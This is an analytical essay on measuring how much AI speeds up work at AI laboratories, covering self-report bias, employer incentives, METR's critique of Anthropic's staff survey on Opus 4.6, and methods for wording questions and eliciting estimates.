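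The third experiment, with 592 people, tested whether practice improves judgement. Participants who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, while those who had worked alone chose it for 27.7%. Working alone was faster on these tasks, but the participants who had used AI were less likely to agree that it was.

The study by Yu and colleagues is a limited guide to the accuracy of staff surveys. It compared group averages, and only 307 people took part in both the prediction and the completion samples, so it did not measure any individual's error. Participants also made predictions, whereas staff surveys ask people to look back. The tasks were so short that typing the prompt took more than half the time with AI. A research engineer who hands an agent a day's work spends a much smaller share of the time on the prompt, so the sizes in the table should not be applied to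 such work.

### Company records and a contrary case

Studies inside organisations have mostly compared people's impressions with records of activity, which are a weak measure of productivity. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) describes one by Stray and colleagues at NAV IT, a Norwegian public-sector IT organisation. They examined two years of records from 703 code repositories, along with interviews and developers' own reports. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), apparently citing the same study, reports that it found no change in the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) among 39 developers. Developers who used the AI assistant nonetheless felt more productive. They could have been right, since someone can produce better work, or the same work with less strain, without making more commits.

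In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said AI tools had increased their productivity. Logs were consistent with this, showing that the number of characters typed rose by 587 a month for AI users and by 75 for non-users. But characters typed are not a measure of how much developers achieved, and the survey answers didn't give the size of the productivity increase, so their error can't be calculated.

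*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of AI coding assistants, finds that positive results are most common in studies of perceived productivity, while objective measures give considerably more neutral and negative results. The wording of questionnaires may explain part of the difference. If an item states that AI makes the respondent faster, someone whom AI has slowed down can only disagree, and the analysis may then count that answer as no effect.

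Self-estimates can also be too low. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Freelance developers with the assistant completed a standard programming task 56% faster than those without it, but estimated their gain at about 35% on average. Writing a basic web server from scratch, with the tests visible, suited the AI far better than working on a mature project with a million lines of code.

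In one trial, AI slowed participants down by 19%, but they estimated a 20% speed-up. In the other, it sped them up by 56%, and they estimated 35%. Perhaps people start from a general belief that AI helps a fair amount and adjust it too little for the specific task. Two trials can't establish this, but if it is true, self-estimates will be too high where AI does badly and too low where it does very well.

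*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh et al., 2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, conjectures that AI's gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code. That would fit both trials, though none of the studies it reviewed was designed to test it.

### Why people misjudge the gain

The explanation with the most direct support is that people mistake less effort for less time. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), an experiment with 1,237 people, participants took as long with AI as without it but reported less mental effort. One developer in METR's trial said that working with AI felt like less effort, while another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using the AI code editor, which makes sense if it made their work more pleasant even while slowing them down.

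The evidence on effort is mixed, however. Yu and colleagues found that people who chose to use AI reported slightly more effort than those who chose to work alone, but people randomly assigned to use AI reported less effort than those assigned to work alone. The random assignment is better evidence of AI's effect, because people who find a task hard may be more likely to choose AI.

People may also forget the time they spend checking and waiting. In the labelled screen recordings from METR's first trial, developers with access to AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and one developer reported spending at least an hour on an attempt with AI before starting again by hand.

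But forgetting the time spent checking and waiting can't explain the whole error. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, checking and waiting would take about 15 of the 119. A developer who forgot all 15 would remember about 104 minutes and conclude that AI had made little difference. The developers actually thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

Large time losses on a few tasks may also cancel out savings on many others. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that METR's data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 2.6% to 82.1% of the tasks. If the true share was near the top of that range, a developer could correctly remember that AI usually saved time and still be wrong about the total, because AI added hours to a handful of tasks.

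Anyone who reports a multiplier has to imagine doing the work without AI. Yu and colleagues' participants did this well for tasks of a minute or two. Imagining a month of research is much harder, and it gets harder as people forget what unaided work is like. One developer in METR's second trial compared going back to working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Such a contrast could easily lead people to overestimate how long unaided work would take.

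### Whether the gap applies to laboratory staff

METR discounted Anthropic's 16-person poll on Opus 4.6 partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

The first trial found that AI slowed developers down and that developers overestimated how much it helped. The slowdown probably doesn't apply to laboratory staff today. The models are much better, and by February 2026 METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier. But staff could still overestimate the benefit even if AI now speeds them up. For example, someone whose true multiplier is 2× could report 3×.

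Several features of laboratory work make continued overestimates more likely. Staff presumably know their code well and rely on unwritten knowledge, both of which reduced AI's usefulness in METR's trial. They also run long-running agents in parallel, which makes time harder to track than it was for developers in early 2025.

A central disagreement is whether experience with AI corrects the error. Kwa attributes part of the gap in the first trial to inexperience with AI, which he says does not apply to Anthropic's staff. The trial offers limited support for this. Developers who had used the AI editor before were slowed down about as much as those who had not. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of practice was sped up by roughly 25%, but a second developer later told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and also had more than 50 hours. Including them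 brought the estimated speed-up to about zero. Laboratory staff now have far more practice than almost anyone in the trial, so these data are weak evidence about them. The experiment in which AI use worsened people's judgement is also weak evidence, since it lasted only a few minutes.

The Copilot trial is the best reason to doubt that the overestimate carries over to laboratory staff, because people in it who gained a lot reported smaller gains than were measured. If laboratory staff now gain more from AI than most people expect, their answers could also be too low.

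No one has published a paired comparison from inside a laboratory. The closest substitute is to compare the 4× that staff reported in the spring with Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5×, which is based on Anthropic's code output. The staff figure is 1.6 times Kwa's, close to the ratio of 1.5 in METR's first trial, but the similarity may be a coincidence. Kwa's estimate depends on assumptions that some of his colleagues reject, and it leaves out AI's help with work other than coding.

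A laboratory could collect better evidence without asking anyone to give up AI. It could repeat METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, and also have participants try both models and estimate the difference before seeing the results. This would show how well its staff judge a speed-up, but not how well they judge the larger gap between current AI and none.

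## How an employer's interests can bias the answers

The developers in METR's trials had little to gain from any particular answer, and in the first trial they still overestimated how much AI helped. Staff at an AI company, their managers and the company itself do have something to gain, and they don't all want the same estimate.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, distinguish motivational bias, which comes from self-interest, social pressure or the person's organisation, from cognitive bias, which comes from faulty reasoning. Motivational bias can be conscious or unconscious. An engineer may skew an answer on purpose, or may sincerely believe a figure because it is flattering. Asking people to be honest would help only with deliberate bias.

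### Who gains from which answer

The table infers each pressure from a person's position. None of the entries is a measured effect.

| | Reasons to prefer a high figure | Reasons to prefer a low figure |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | Owns shares in the company; is proud of the product; has a performance review or leaderboard that rewards AI use | Knows that a high figure could delay a launch; fears the company will decide it needs fewer people |
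| Manager | Has to show that the team has adopted AI; wants a larger budget for using it | Wants to hire, and a high figure weakens the case |
| Company | Wants to impress investors and customers | Wants to stay below a capability threshold, avoid delay or regulation, and tell competitors little |

Equity is the most obvious upward pressure on answers, and it probably acts more by shaping what employees believe than by giving them a reason to lie. Someone whose savings depend on AI transforming research has a reason to notice the times when it speeds up their work, even if they have no hope of influencing the survey's result. Lying would gain them almost nothing. If one person in a poll of 130 doubles their answer, a geometric mean of 4× rises to about 4.02×, which will not change what anyone's shares are worth.

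Performance reviews give staff a more direct reason to overstate how much AI helps them. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff in an April 2025 memo that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. At a company with such a rule, an engineer who reports no gain from AI is close to admitting poor performance, particularly if a manager can see the answer. A leaderboard that ranks people by how much they use AI would create the same incentive.

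The pressures to give low answers are strongest when respondents know that a safety decision depends on the survey. At the start of its questionnaire on Opus 4.6, Anthropic told staff that the survey was a main input on ruling out a capability threshold. A respondent who wanted the model released could tell that a low answer would help.

The direction of the bias from secrecy is less certain. A company that wants secrecy has reason to publish less, and a vague phrase such as "significantly faster" could cover a figure above or below the one that readers imagine. A company's interest in safety can also bias figures upwards as well as downwards. Brinsa notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, named AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern in September 2026, and called on the industry to slow down. High internal figures support that argument.

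The same survey can give staff reasons to answer high on one question and low on another. Anthropic asked 16 staff to estimate how much Opus 4.6 increased their own productivity, where pride and equity favour a high answer. It also asked whether the model could soon replace an entry-level colleague, where a "yes" could have triggered the threshold. The median estimate was a 2× gain, and Anthropic reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. Both results fit the incentives, but they also fit honest answers about a helpful model that couldn't do a whole job. The answers alone therefore can't show whether incentives had any effect.

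A surveyor therefore has to consider what respondents thought a question was for before adjusting their answers, rather than apply one "employer discount" to everything a laboratory's staff say.

### Belief, answer and summary

Bias can enter when a person forms a belief, when they answer the survey, and when the employer publishes a summary. Suppose AI doubles an engineer's output. The engineer believes the gain is 3× but writes 2.5× because a higher figure might cause trouble, and the company then announces that gains "remain below 3×". An anonymous survey might raise the engineer's answer to 3×, which is further from the truth. The company's statement is accurate but leaves out most of what it knows.

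Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, showed that having a stake in a dispute can change what people privately believe about it. Participants read the same file on a lawsuit over a road accident, took the side of the plaintiff or the defendant, and predicted what a judge had awarded, on a scale up to $100,000. They earned a bonus for accuracy, so shading their predictions could only lose them money. When participants knew their side before they read the file, plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants. When they learned it afterwards, the difference was about $6,900. Knowing their side beforehand apparently changed how they read the evidence.

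This is discouraging for staff surveys, because employees know which side they are on long before they answer one. Rewards for accuracy did not remove the bias in the experiment, although participants had no chance to learn from repeated feedback.

The second stage depends on who can see the answer. Brinsa reports that the figure of about 12× that Anthropic's staff gave for their most capable internal model in October came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Staff voted with emoji reactions, which normally let colleagues see who voted for what. Someone who thought the true figure was 2× would have had to say so in front of people who had already chosen something much higher. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

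Follow-up conversations can also change answers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) reports that five of the 16 respondents on Opus 4.6 gave answers that implied higher risk, and that Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they had meant. Anthropic concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that these conversations put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them.

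Even without pressure, following up only with people who gave one of the answers biases the result. Suppose two of the five had misread the question, and so had two of the other 11. Talking only to the five would correct the first two mistakes but not the other two, so the survey would show less risk than the respondents believed. The surveyor could avoid this by following up with everyone, or with a random sample from each group.

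The follow-ups also led to an error in the published summary. Anthropic's February report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and removed the objection from the updated version of its review.

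One answer out of 16 has little effect on an average, but it can overturn a claim that nobody believes something. The way a company summarises a survey therefore determines how much one doubtful answer, or one reluctant employee, can change the reported result.

### METR's review of the August 2026 Risk Report

The best-documented difference between what a laboratory believed and what it published concerns its estimate of the company's overall speed-up, not a staff poll. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". That message reached investors through Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), which also reported that Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into the company's production systems.

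The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but acknowledged that it could be too low. METR had calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, and the company's belief that its estimate was too high supports the sentence, if anything. But a reader could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.95. The company's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so 1.2 suggests there is time to prepare, while 1.95 suggests there may be none. METR, after all, thought the July models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

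Anthropic told METR that it made redactions from the wider assessment of acceleration to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and now the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

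That is a good reason to withhold training metrics, but a weaker reason to write "not yet by a factor of 2" instead of "about 2", since "about 2" would hardly help a competitor. The wording could reflect a wish to stay clear of the threshold or ordinary caution about an estimate the company thought was too high, and one sentence isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The public knows about the difference only because Anthropic also gave METR the private version.

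The November IPO filing that Cotra quotes suggests the opposite, since it warns investors that the company might soon meet the threshold. This doesn't establish that Anthropic gave investors a high figure and safety readers a low one, because the documents are nearly three months apart, the models improved in that time, and companies have legal reasons to warn investors about anything that might go wrong. A fairer test would compare statements made to different audiences in the same week.

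Outside review can catch such differences, but the terms of the review matter. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed another part of the August report for METR, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any of the text. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. For the November review, METR described a right to redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used it. This is better for readers, because a reviewer who fears a veto may soften a criticism before the company ever sees it. (There is no evidence that Jurkovic and colleagues did.)

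The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also gave its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes and began by noting the conflict of interest in having a Claude model assess Anthropic's work. A model can compare a draft with far more internal records than an outside reviewer could read, but Anthropic trained this model and chose which records it could access.

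### Securities analysts

Researchers in other fields have measured how much an employer's interests change expert judgements. Banks that help companies sell shares also employ analysts who advise investors on whether to buy those shares. A favourable rating pleases the bank's client, much as a high productivity figure might please an AI company's investors.

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied companies that had recently gone public. In the month after the rules first allowed analysts to comment on a company, those at the bank that had led its share sale issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts elsewhere. The shares they recommended went on to do worse than those recommended by analysts at other firms, which is hard to explain if the bank's analysts simply knew the companies better.

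The effect depends on what the analyst is estimating. In *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations* (1998), Lin and McNichols compared analysts whose bank had the company as a client with analysts whose bank did not. The first group gave more favourable recommendations and higher long-term growth forecasts, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. A company soon reports its earnings, which shows whose forecasts were wrong, but long-term growth forecasts take years to check and recommendations are partly opinion.

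A staff member's estimate of their productivity multiplier is more like the growth forecast, because nobody can observe the same month without AI. The analysts' bias appeared in this kind of judgement.

Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006), however, in *Which Types of Analyst Firms Are More Optimistic?*, found that analysts at firms that sold new shares for clients were less optimistic on average than analysts at brokers that did not. The brokers had their own incentive, since they earned commission when customers traded. Analysts at the largest banks, which had the most reputation to lose, were especially restrained. A surveyor who considered only the best-known conflict, the one that comes from selling new shares, would have expected the brokers' analysts to be less optimistic.

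### Energy experts and sponsored research

Governments ask experts what energy technologies will cost, and the experts often work for organisations that would gain from investment in those technologies. Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The Future Costs of Nuclear Power Using Multiple Expert Elicitations*, combined three such exercises from the United States and Europe. After adjusting for other differences, they found that experts from industry expected costs in 2030 to be 32% higher than academics did, and experts from the public sector expected them to be 14% higher.

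Industry experts gave higher cost estimates, although one might have expected them to understate costs. They may have known more about how reactor projects go wrong, or they may have given high estimates because these help to justify public support. The data can't separate these explanations. Region mattered as well as affiliation, since American experts gave median costs 22% lower than European ones.

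This pattern did not appear for solar power. *The Effects of Expert Selection, Elicitation Design, and R&D Assumptions on Experts' Estimates of the Future Costs of Photovoltaics* (Verdolini, Anadón and colleagues, 2015) analysed five studies covering 65 experts. Neither the type of employer nor nationality affected the central estimates, but experts interviewed in person were more optimistic than those who answered online. With only 65 experts, though, the analysis could have missed a modest effect of employer type.

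Medicine has more evidence on what happens when a sponsor controls the study. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their conclusions were only 0.83 times as likely to agree with their results.

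The sponsored studies were no worse on standard quality checks, and were better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. A sponsor can influence the outcome before the study is run, by choosing what to compare, or afterwards, by choosing what to emphasise. An AI company that runs its own survey controls both choices, and a large sample with a good response rate would not reveal that influence. The gap between the sponsored studies' results and their conclusions is the closest parallel to a published survey summary that slants the staff's answers.

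Google's workforce is perhaps the most similar. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, examined markets at three companies where staff traded contracts on future events, so that prices worked as probabilities. At Google, prices overstated the probability of outcomes that were good for the company, even though traders did better by being right. The bias shrank over time, and more experienced traders bet against it. Across the three companies, the markets still beat the forecasts of in-house experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. Employees with a stake in the company were therefore biased but still informative, which is a reason to keep surveying them.

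In most of these comparisons, people and employers chose each other, so the opinion may have come before the affiliation. A bank may win a client because its analyst already liked the company, and an engineer may join an AI laboratory because they already expected AI to transform research. A difference between groups therefore shows that affiliation predicts the answer, but not that the stake caused it. The lawsuit experiment avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the sides.

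### What is known about AI laboratories

No one has published a measurement of how incentives change the answers in an AI laboratory's staff survey. METR thought it plausible that the framing of the Opus 4.6 questionnaire made low-risk answers somewhat more likely, but it judged this from reading the questions, without a comparison group.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In the forecasts for METR's first trial, the machine learning experts, some of whom worked at AI companies, were no more optimistic than the economists. Both groups greatly overestimated the speed-up, so people can evidently make this error without having a stake in the industry.

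Anthropic's staff don't all give the answer that suits their employer. Brinsa reports that they had no consensus on how much of the company's acceleration came from AI, and that one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. This disagreement is evidence against strong pressure in one direction, though opposing pressures could also produce it.

Outsiders can also discount staff answers too much, since people with an interest in the result can still be right. Mowshowitz argues that people inside the laboratories had been saying for some time that research was accelerating, and that those surprised by METR's findings should have taken those insiders more seriously. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up in progress of only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026, while METR's central estimate was about 2×.

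A laboratory could measure the effect with an experiment on its own survey. It would tell a random half of respondents that the results would inform a threshold decision and the other half that they would guide spending on tools. Both statements would have to be true. The ratio of the two groups' geometric means would estimate how much the stated purpose changes the answers. The experiment would not detect a bias that both groups share, such as one from owning equity in the laboratory.

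Sample size limits the differences such an experiment could detect. Suppose about two-thirds of answers fall within a factor of 1.8 of the geometric mean. With 65 people in each half, the survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third between the groups, which is roughly the gap between industry and academic experts on nuclear costs. It would usually miss a difference of 10%. An estimate of 1.97 is so close to the threshold that an error much smaller than 10% can put it on the wrong side.

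## Choosing respondents, wording the questions and eliciting ranges

A surveyor can choose who gets the questionnaire and what goes in it, but can't remove an engineer's stake in the company. Anthropic's survey on Claude Opus 4.6 is the best-documented example of these choices, because METR saw the questions and published its objections to them.

### Whom to ask

To estimate what the average member of staff gains from AI, a surveyor should draw names at random from the staff list and then work hard to get answers from them. Posting a link in a chat channel produces a sample of volunteers, and so does a random draw that most people ignore. Suppose a company invites 200 people and the 60 who reply report a geometric mean speed-up of 3×. If the other 140 would have averaged 1.5×, the mean for all 200 is about 1.85×. Answers from 28 of 30 randomly chosen staff would be better evidence than those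 60 replies.

Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on heavy users of Claude, whose jobs may be unusually easy to automate. For Opus 4.6, it therefore deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles, though the sample was still not random. It also recognized that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. The mean gain was lower than among the heavy users surveyed in November, even though the model was newer. Surveyors can address both problems by recording how many hours each person has used the model and reporting the results separately for light and heavy users.

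METR favours managers and productivity researchers as respondents. It expects them to give more grounded and less biased answers about value because they are closer to the people who decide what AI tools are worth to the company. This is plausible, but METR has not tested it. A manager can compare people who took up AI early with people who took it up late, but doesn't see the time an engineer lost to a bad suggestion. Managers also tend to see the same dashboards and attend the same meetings, so their errors are probably similar. If those errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 12 managers' estimates is only about as precise as the average of two independent ones.

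Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, cares less about representativeness. He would most like to hear from employees who understand exactly how the definitions of uplift differ and are interested in AI forecasting. He guesses that reasonably informed Anthropic staff who have thought about serial labour acceleration would put it closer to 1.5× than to 4×. If he is right, much of the 4× in the Mythos Preview poll came from respondents estimating something other than serial labour acceleration.

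The drawback is that people who follow AI forecasting may share a view of where AI is going, and a surveyor who picks "people who understand the question" can end up with people who agree with the surveyor. A short written test would make the choice less arbitrary. For example, candidates could work out the value multiplier for the researcher whose 20-hour dashboard was worth two hours of ordinary work. Anyone who answers 1.025× could join the panel, whatever they think the company's multiplier is.

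These groups know different things, so it makes sense to ask them different questions. A random sample of staff can describe their own work over the last month. A panel of perhaps eight to twelve people who have passed the test, including some managers, can then use those answers to estimate the figure for the whole company. Greenblatt would prefer a third party to run such surveys, which would also make them comparable between companies. METR wants to ask the same people the same questions repeatedly, so that it can compare their forecasts from one year with what they report the next.

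Interviews are slower but are a good way to find out what a questionnaire should ask. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. Two expected that within five years AI agents would implement experiments from a written description, which could automate half or more of what they did. Another thought a productivity gain of 20% to 50% was an extremely optimistic upper bound. A questionnaire would have recorded this disagreement, but the interviews also showed which tasks each person had in mind and what obstacles they saw, such as unreliability and weak long-term planning.

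### METR's objections to the Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (grade L4) within three months. The company asked respondents to assume some improvement in tooling and scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works on long tasks. Eleven of the 16 said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it.

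Several of the last five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with these. Some had said, for instance, that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic held follow-up conversations with the five partly because of these inconsistencies.

METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. One assessed the report as it stood, and the other allowed for corrections METR expected. METR called problems "minor" if they were very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, "significant" if they added meaningful uncertainty without changing it, and "critical" if they would probably change it. METR found no critical problems.

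| Problem with the survey | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer available covered every probability below 50% | Significant |
| Staff are probably poor judges of how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant (original version only) |
| The title, opening and a table label suggested the expected answer | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
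| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| The Risk Report left out the word "modest" when describing the assumed improvements | Minor (original version only) |

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same option as someone who thought the idea was absurd. If all 16 participants had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. The company wanted to show that the risk was very low, so it needed to know whether its staff meant 1% or 40%, which it could not have learned by asking more people the same question.

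METR was especially doubtful that people could judge how much better tooling would improve a model they had not used much. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.6 sped up low-level code 190× with the standard scaffold and 427× with an experimental one. An engineer who had used only the standard scaffold would have had little reason to expect that difference. Some respondents' experience was also with versions of the model that came before the final one.

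The form's title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the AI Safety Level that Anthropic hoped to rule out. The table with the key question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR did not object to Anthropic telling staff what the survey was for, but thought the label might anchor them towards understating what the model could do.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed. Part of the outside evidence did not exist in February, so Anthropic's decision at the time depended much more on the survey than METR's later conclusion did.

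METR also pointed out that even a perfect answer to this question would leave out part of the risk. AI could speed up progress enormously without full automation, by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people still chose the research direction. A survey therefore needs a question about acceleration as well as one about replacement.

### Rewriting the question

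METR recommended neutral wording and either an option such as "<1%" or a free choice of percentage. A version that follows this advice might read:

> Think of all the work a newly hired L4 researcher or engineer in your team would do in three months. Suppose a few colleagues spent three months improving the tools and scaffolding around Opus 4.6, without retraining it. How likely is it that the model could then do all of that work to the same standard, with no more supervision than a new hire gets?
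>
> Give any percentage from 0 to 100, or write "can't judge".

The phrase "a few colleagues" gives everyone roughly the same idea of a modest improvement. The comparison with a new hire's supervision matters because some respondents said Opus 4.6 could already finish a week of L4 work in under a day if a person guided it. The "can't judge" option separates people who don't know from people who skipped the question, and neither group should count as a "no". Anthropic could still tell staff that the answers would inform a safety decision, as long as it didn't tell them which answer it expected. The wording is untested and would need a pilot.

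Small changes in wording can greatly change even experts' answers. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116, although the two sound nearly the same. Owen took differences of this kind as a sign that such forecasts are not robust.

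Percentages can be ambiguous in questions about productivity. Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff what "percentage speed-up" they get from AI on each kind of task. A person who now finishes a ten-hour task in five hours might write 50%, because they save half the time, or 100%, because they can do twice as much. A surveyor can avoid this by asking for hours or months and calculating the multiplier from the answers.

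Chan and colleagues propose going through the work by type of task, which probably helps people remember it. But they warn that staff may leave out tasks that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of them as part of their job. The list of tasks should therefore include what the respondent's team did a year ago, even if no one still does it by hand.

Surveys often offer ranges to choose from, and those ranges can influence the answers. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response Scales*, asked Germans how much television they watched each day. When the options ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% chose the top one. When the lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", 38% chose a higher one. People seem to treat the middle of a scale as normal. An engineer offered options from 1× to 20× might likewise report a higher speed-up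 than one offered 0.5× to 3×, so a blank box is safer for multipliers.

### Anonymity, time and follow-up

Anonymity is hard to combine with follow-up questions and repeated surveys, since both require someone to know who gave which answer. An outside organisation can hold the list of names and give the company only code numbers. But code numbers give little protection in a sample of 16 if the results also show each person's team and seniority, because colleagues may be able to identify them. The company should therefore receive these details only for groups of several people.

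Respondents also need time to think. METR thought it quite possible that people in its survey of 349 technical workers gave higher multipliers than they would have after longer reflection. Many also complained of survey fatigue, and METR's first suggestion for improving the survey was to shorten it. This favours asking three or four questions, with ten minutes for each, over running an emoji poll. Most survey software can record how long each person spends, and the company should publish that figure with the results.

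Anthropic was right to go back to respondents whose answers seemed contradictory, but it would have been better to decide in advance what counted as a contradiction and apply the same test to all 16. Someone who said "unlikely" but also reported handing week-long projects to the model would then have received a call too. The interviewer should use one script for everyone, and the company should publish the answers from before and after the calls.

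Anthropic also had no rule for how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold, though it expected a model at that level to get many, across most or all areas of its work. Writing down a cutoff before the survey starts, such as a median probability above 10%, prevents suspicion that the company chose it to fit the results.

### Asking for a range

A respondent who writes "2×" may be nearly certain that the true figure is between 1.8× and 2.2×, or may have almost no idea. To find out, a surveyor can ask for three percentiles of the respondent's uncertainty:

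- The 5th percentile is a value so low that they see only a 1-in-20 chance of the truth being lower.
- The 95th is a value so high that they see only a 1-in-20 chance of the truth being higher.
- The 50th, or median, is a value they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below.

Surveyors usually ask for the extremes before the median, because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. An engineer might answer 1.2×, 4× and 1.8×, in that order. The surveyor can then ask the engineer to choose between two imaginary bets for the same prize. The engineer wins the first if the true multiplier lies between 1.2× and 4×, and the second if they draw a red ball from a bag with nine red balls and one white. If they prefer the bag, their range is too narrow, and they should widen it until neither bet seems better.

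The form has to make clear that the range should reflect how unsure the engineer is about their own average multiplier for the month. It should not reflect differences between colleagues or variation from week to week, even though an engineer's multiplier may be 1× in one week and 5× in another.

People's ranges are usually much too narrow. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that ranges on general-knowledge questions were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If an engineer's range of 1.5× to 2.7× were too narrow by the same proportion, widening it on a logarithmic scale would give a range from just under 1× to about 4.2×, so an engineer who seemed sure of a large gain could not rule out having no gain.

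The four-step question reduces this overconfidence. Instead of fixing the level of confidence, the surveyor asks:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested this format with epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. When the experts' ranges were adjusted to a common 80% confidence level, they contained the true value 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, but less so than those in most earlier studies. The four-step format also produced less overconfidence than one that asked for 80% ranges directly. That comparison came from two small studies with 58 people in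 total, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

To compare people who chose different levels of confidence, the surveyor rescales their ranges to the same level. The standard rule multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by the desired confidence divided by the stated confidence. For example, suppose someone's best guess is 2× and they are 60% confident that the speed-up is between 1.2× and 3×. Converting this to a 90% range multiplies the distances by 1.5, which on a logarithmic scale gives 0.93× to 3.7×. The rule is approximate. If the person's uncertainty follows a bell curve on that scale, the right factor is about 1.95, and the range becomes 0.74× to 4.4×.

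### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Structured group procedures work best when everyone estimates the same quantity, such as the company's serial labour acceleration or the chance that a model could replace an entry-level researcher. They are less useful for estimating each person's own multiplier, since colleagues know little about it.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Panel members, who never meet, each send a facilitator an estimate and their reasons. The facilitator returns an anonymous summary, usually with the median, the spread and the arguments for unusually high or low figures. Members then revise their estimates privately. After two or three rounds, or when the answers stop changing, the facilitator takes the median as the group's estimate.

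*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews experiments on the Delphi method. Delphi was more accurate than averaging separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it was more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Many of these experiments asked students general-knowledge questions, which is quite different from asking engineers to judge their own company. Answers that converge are not necessarily more accurate, since people may just be moving towards the majority.

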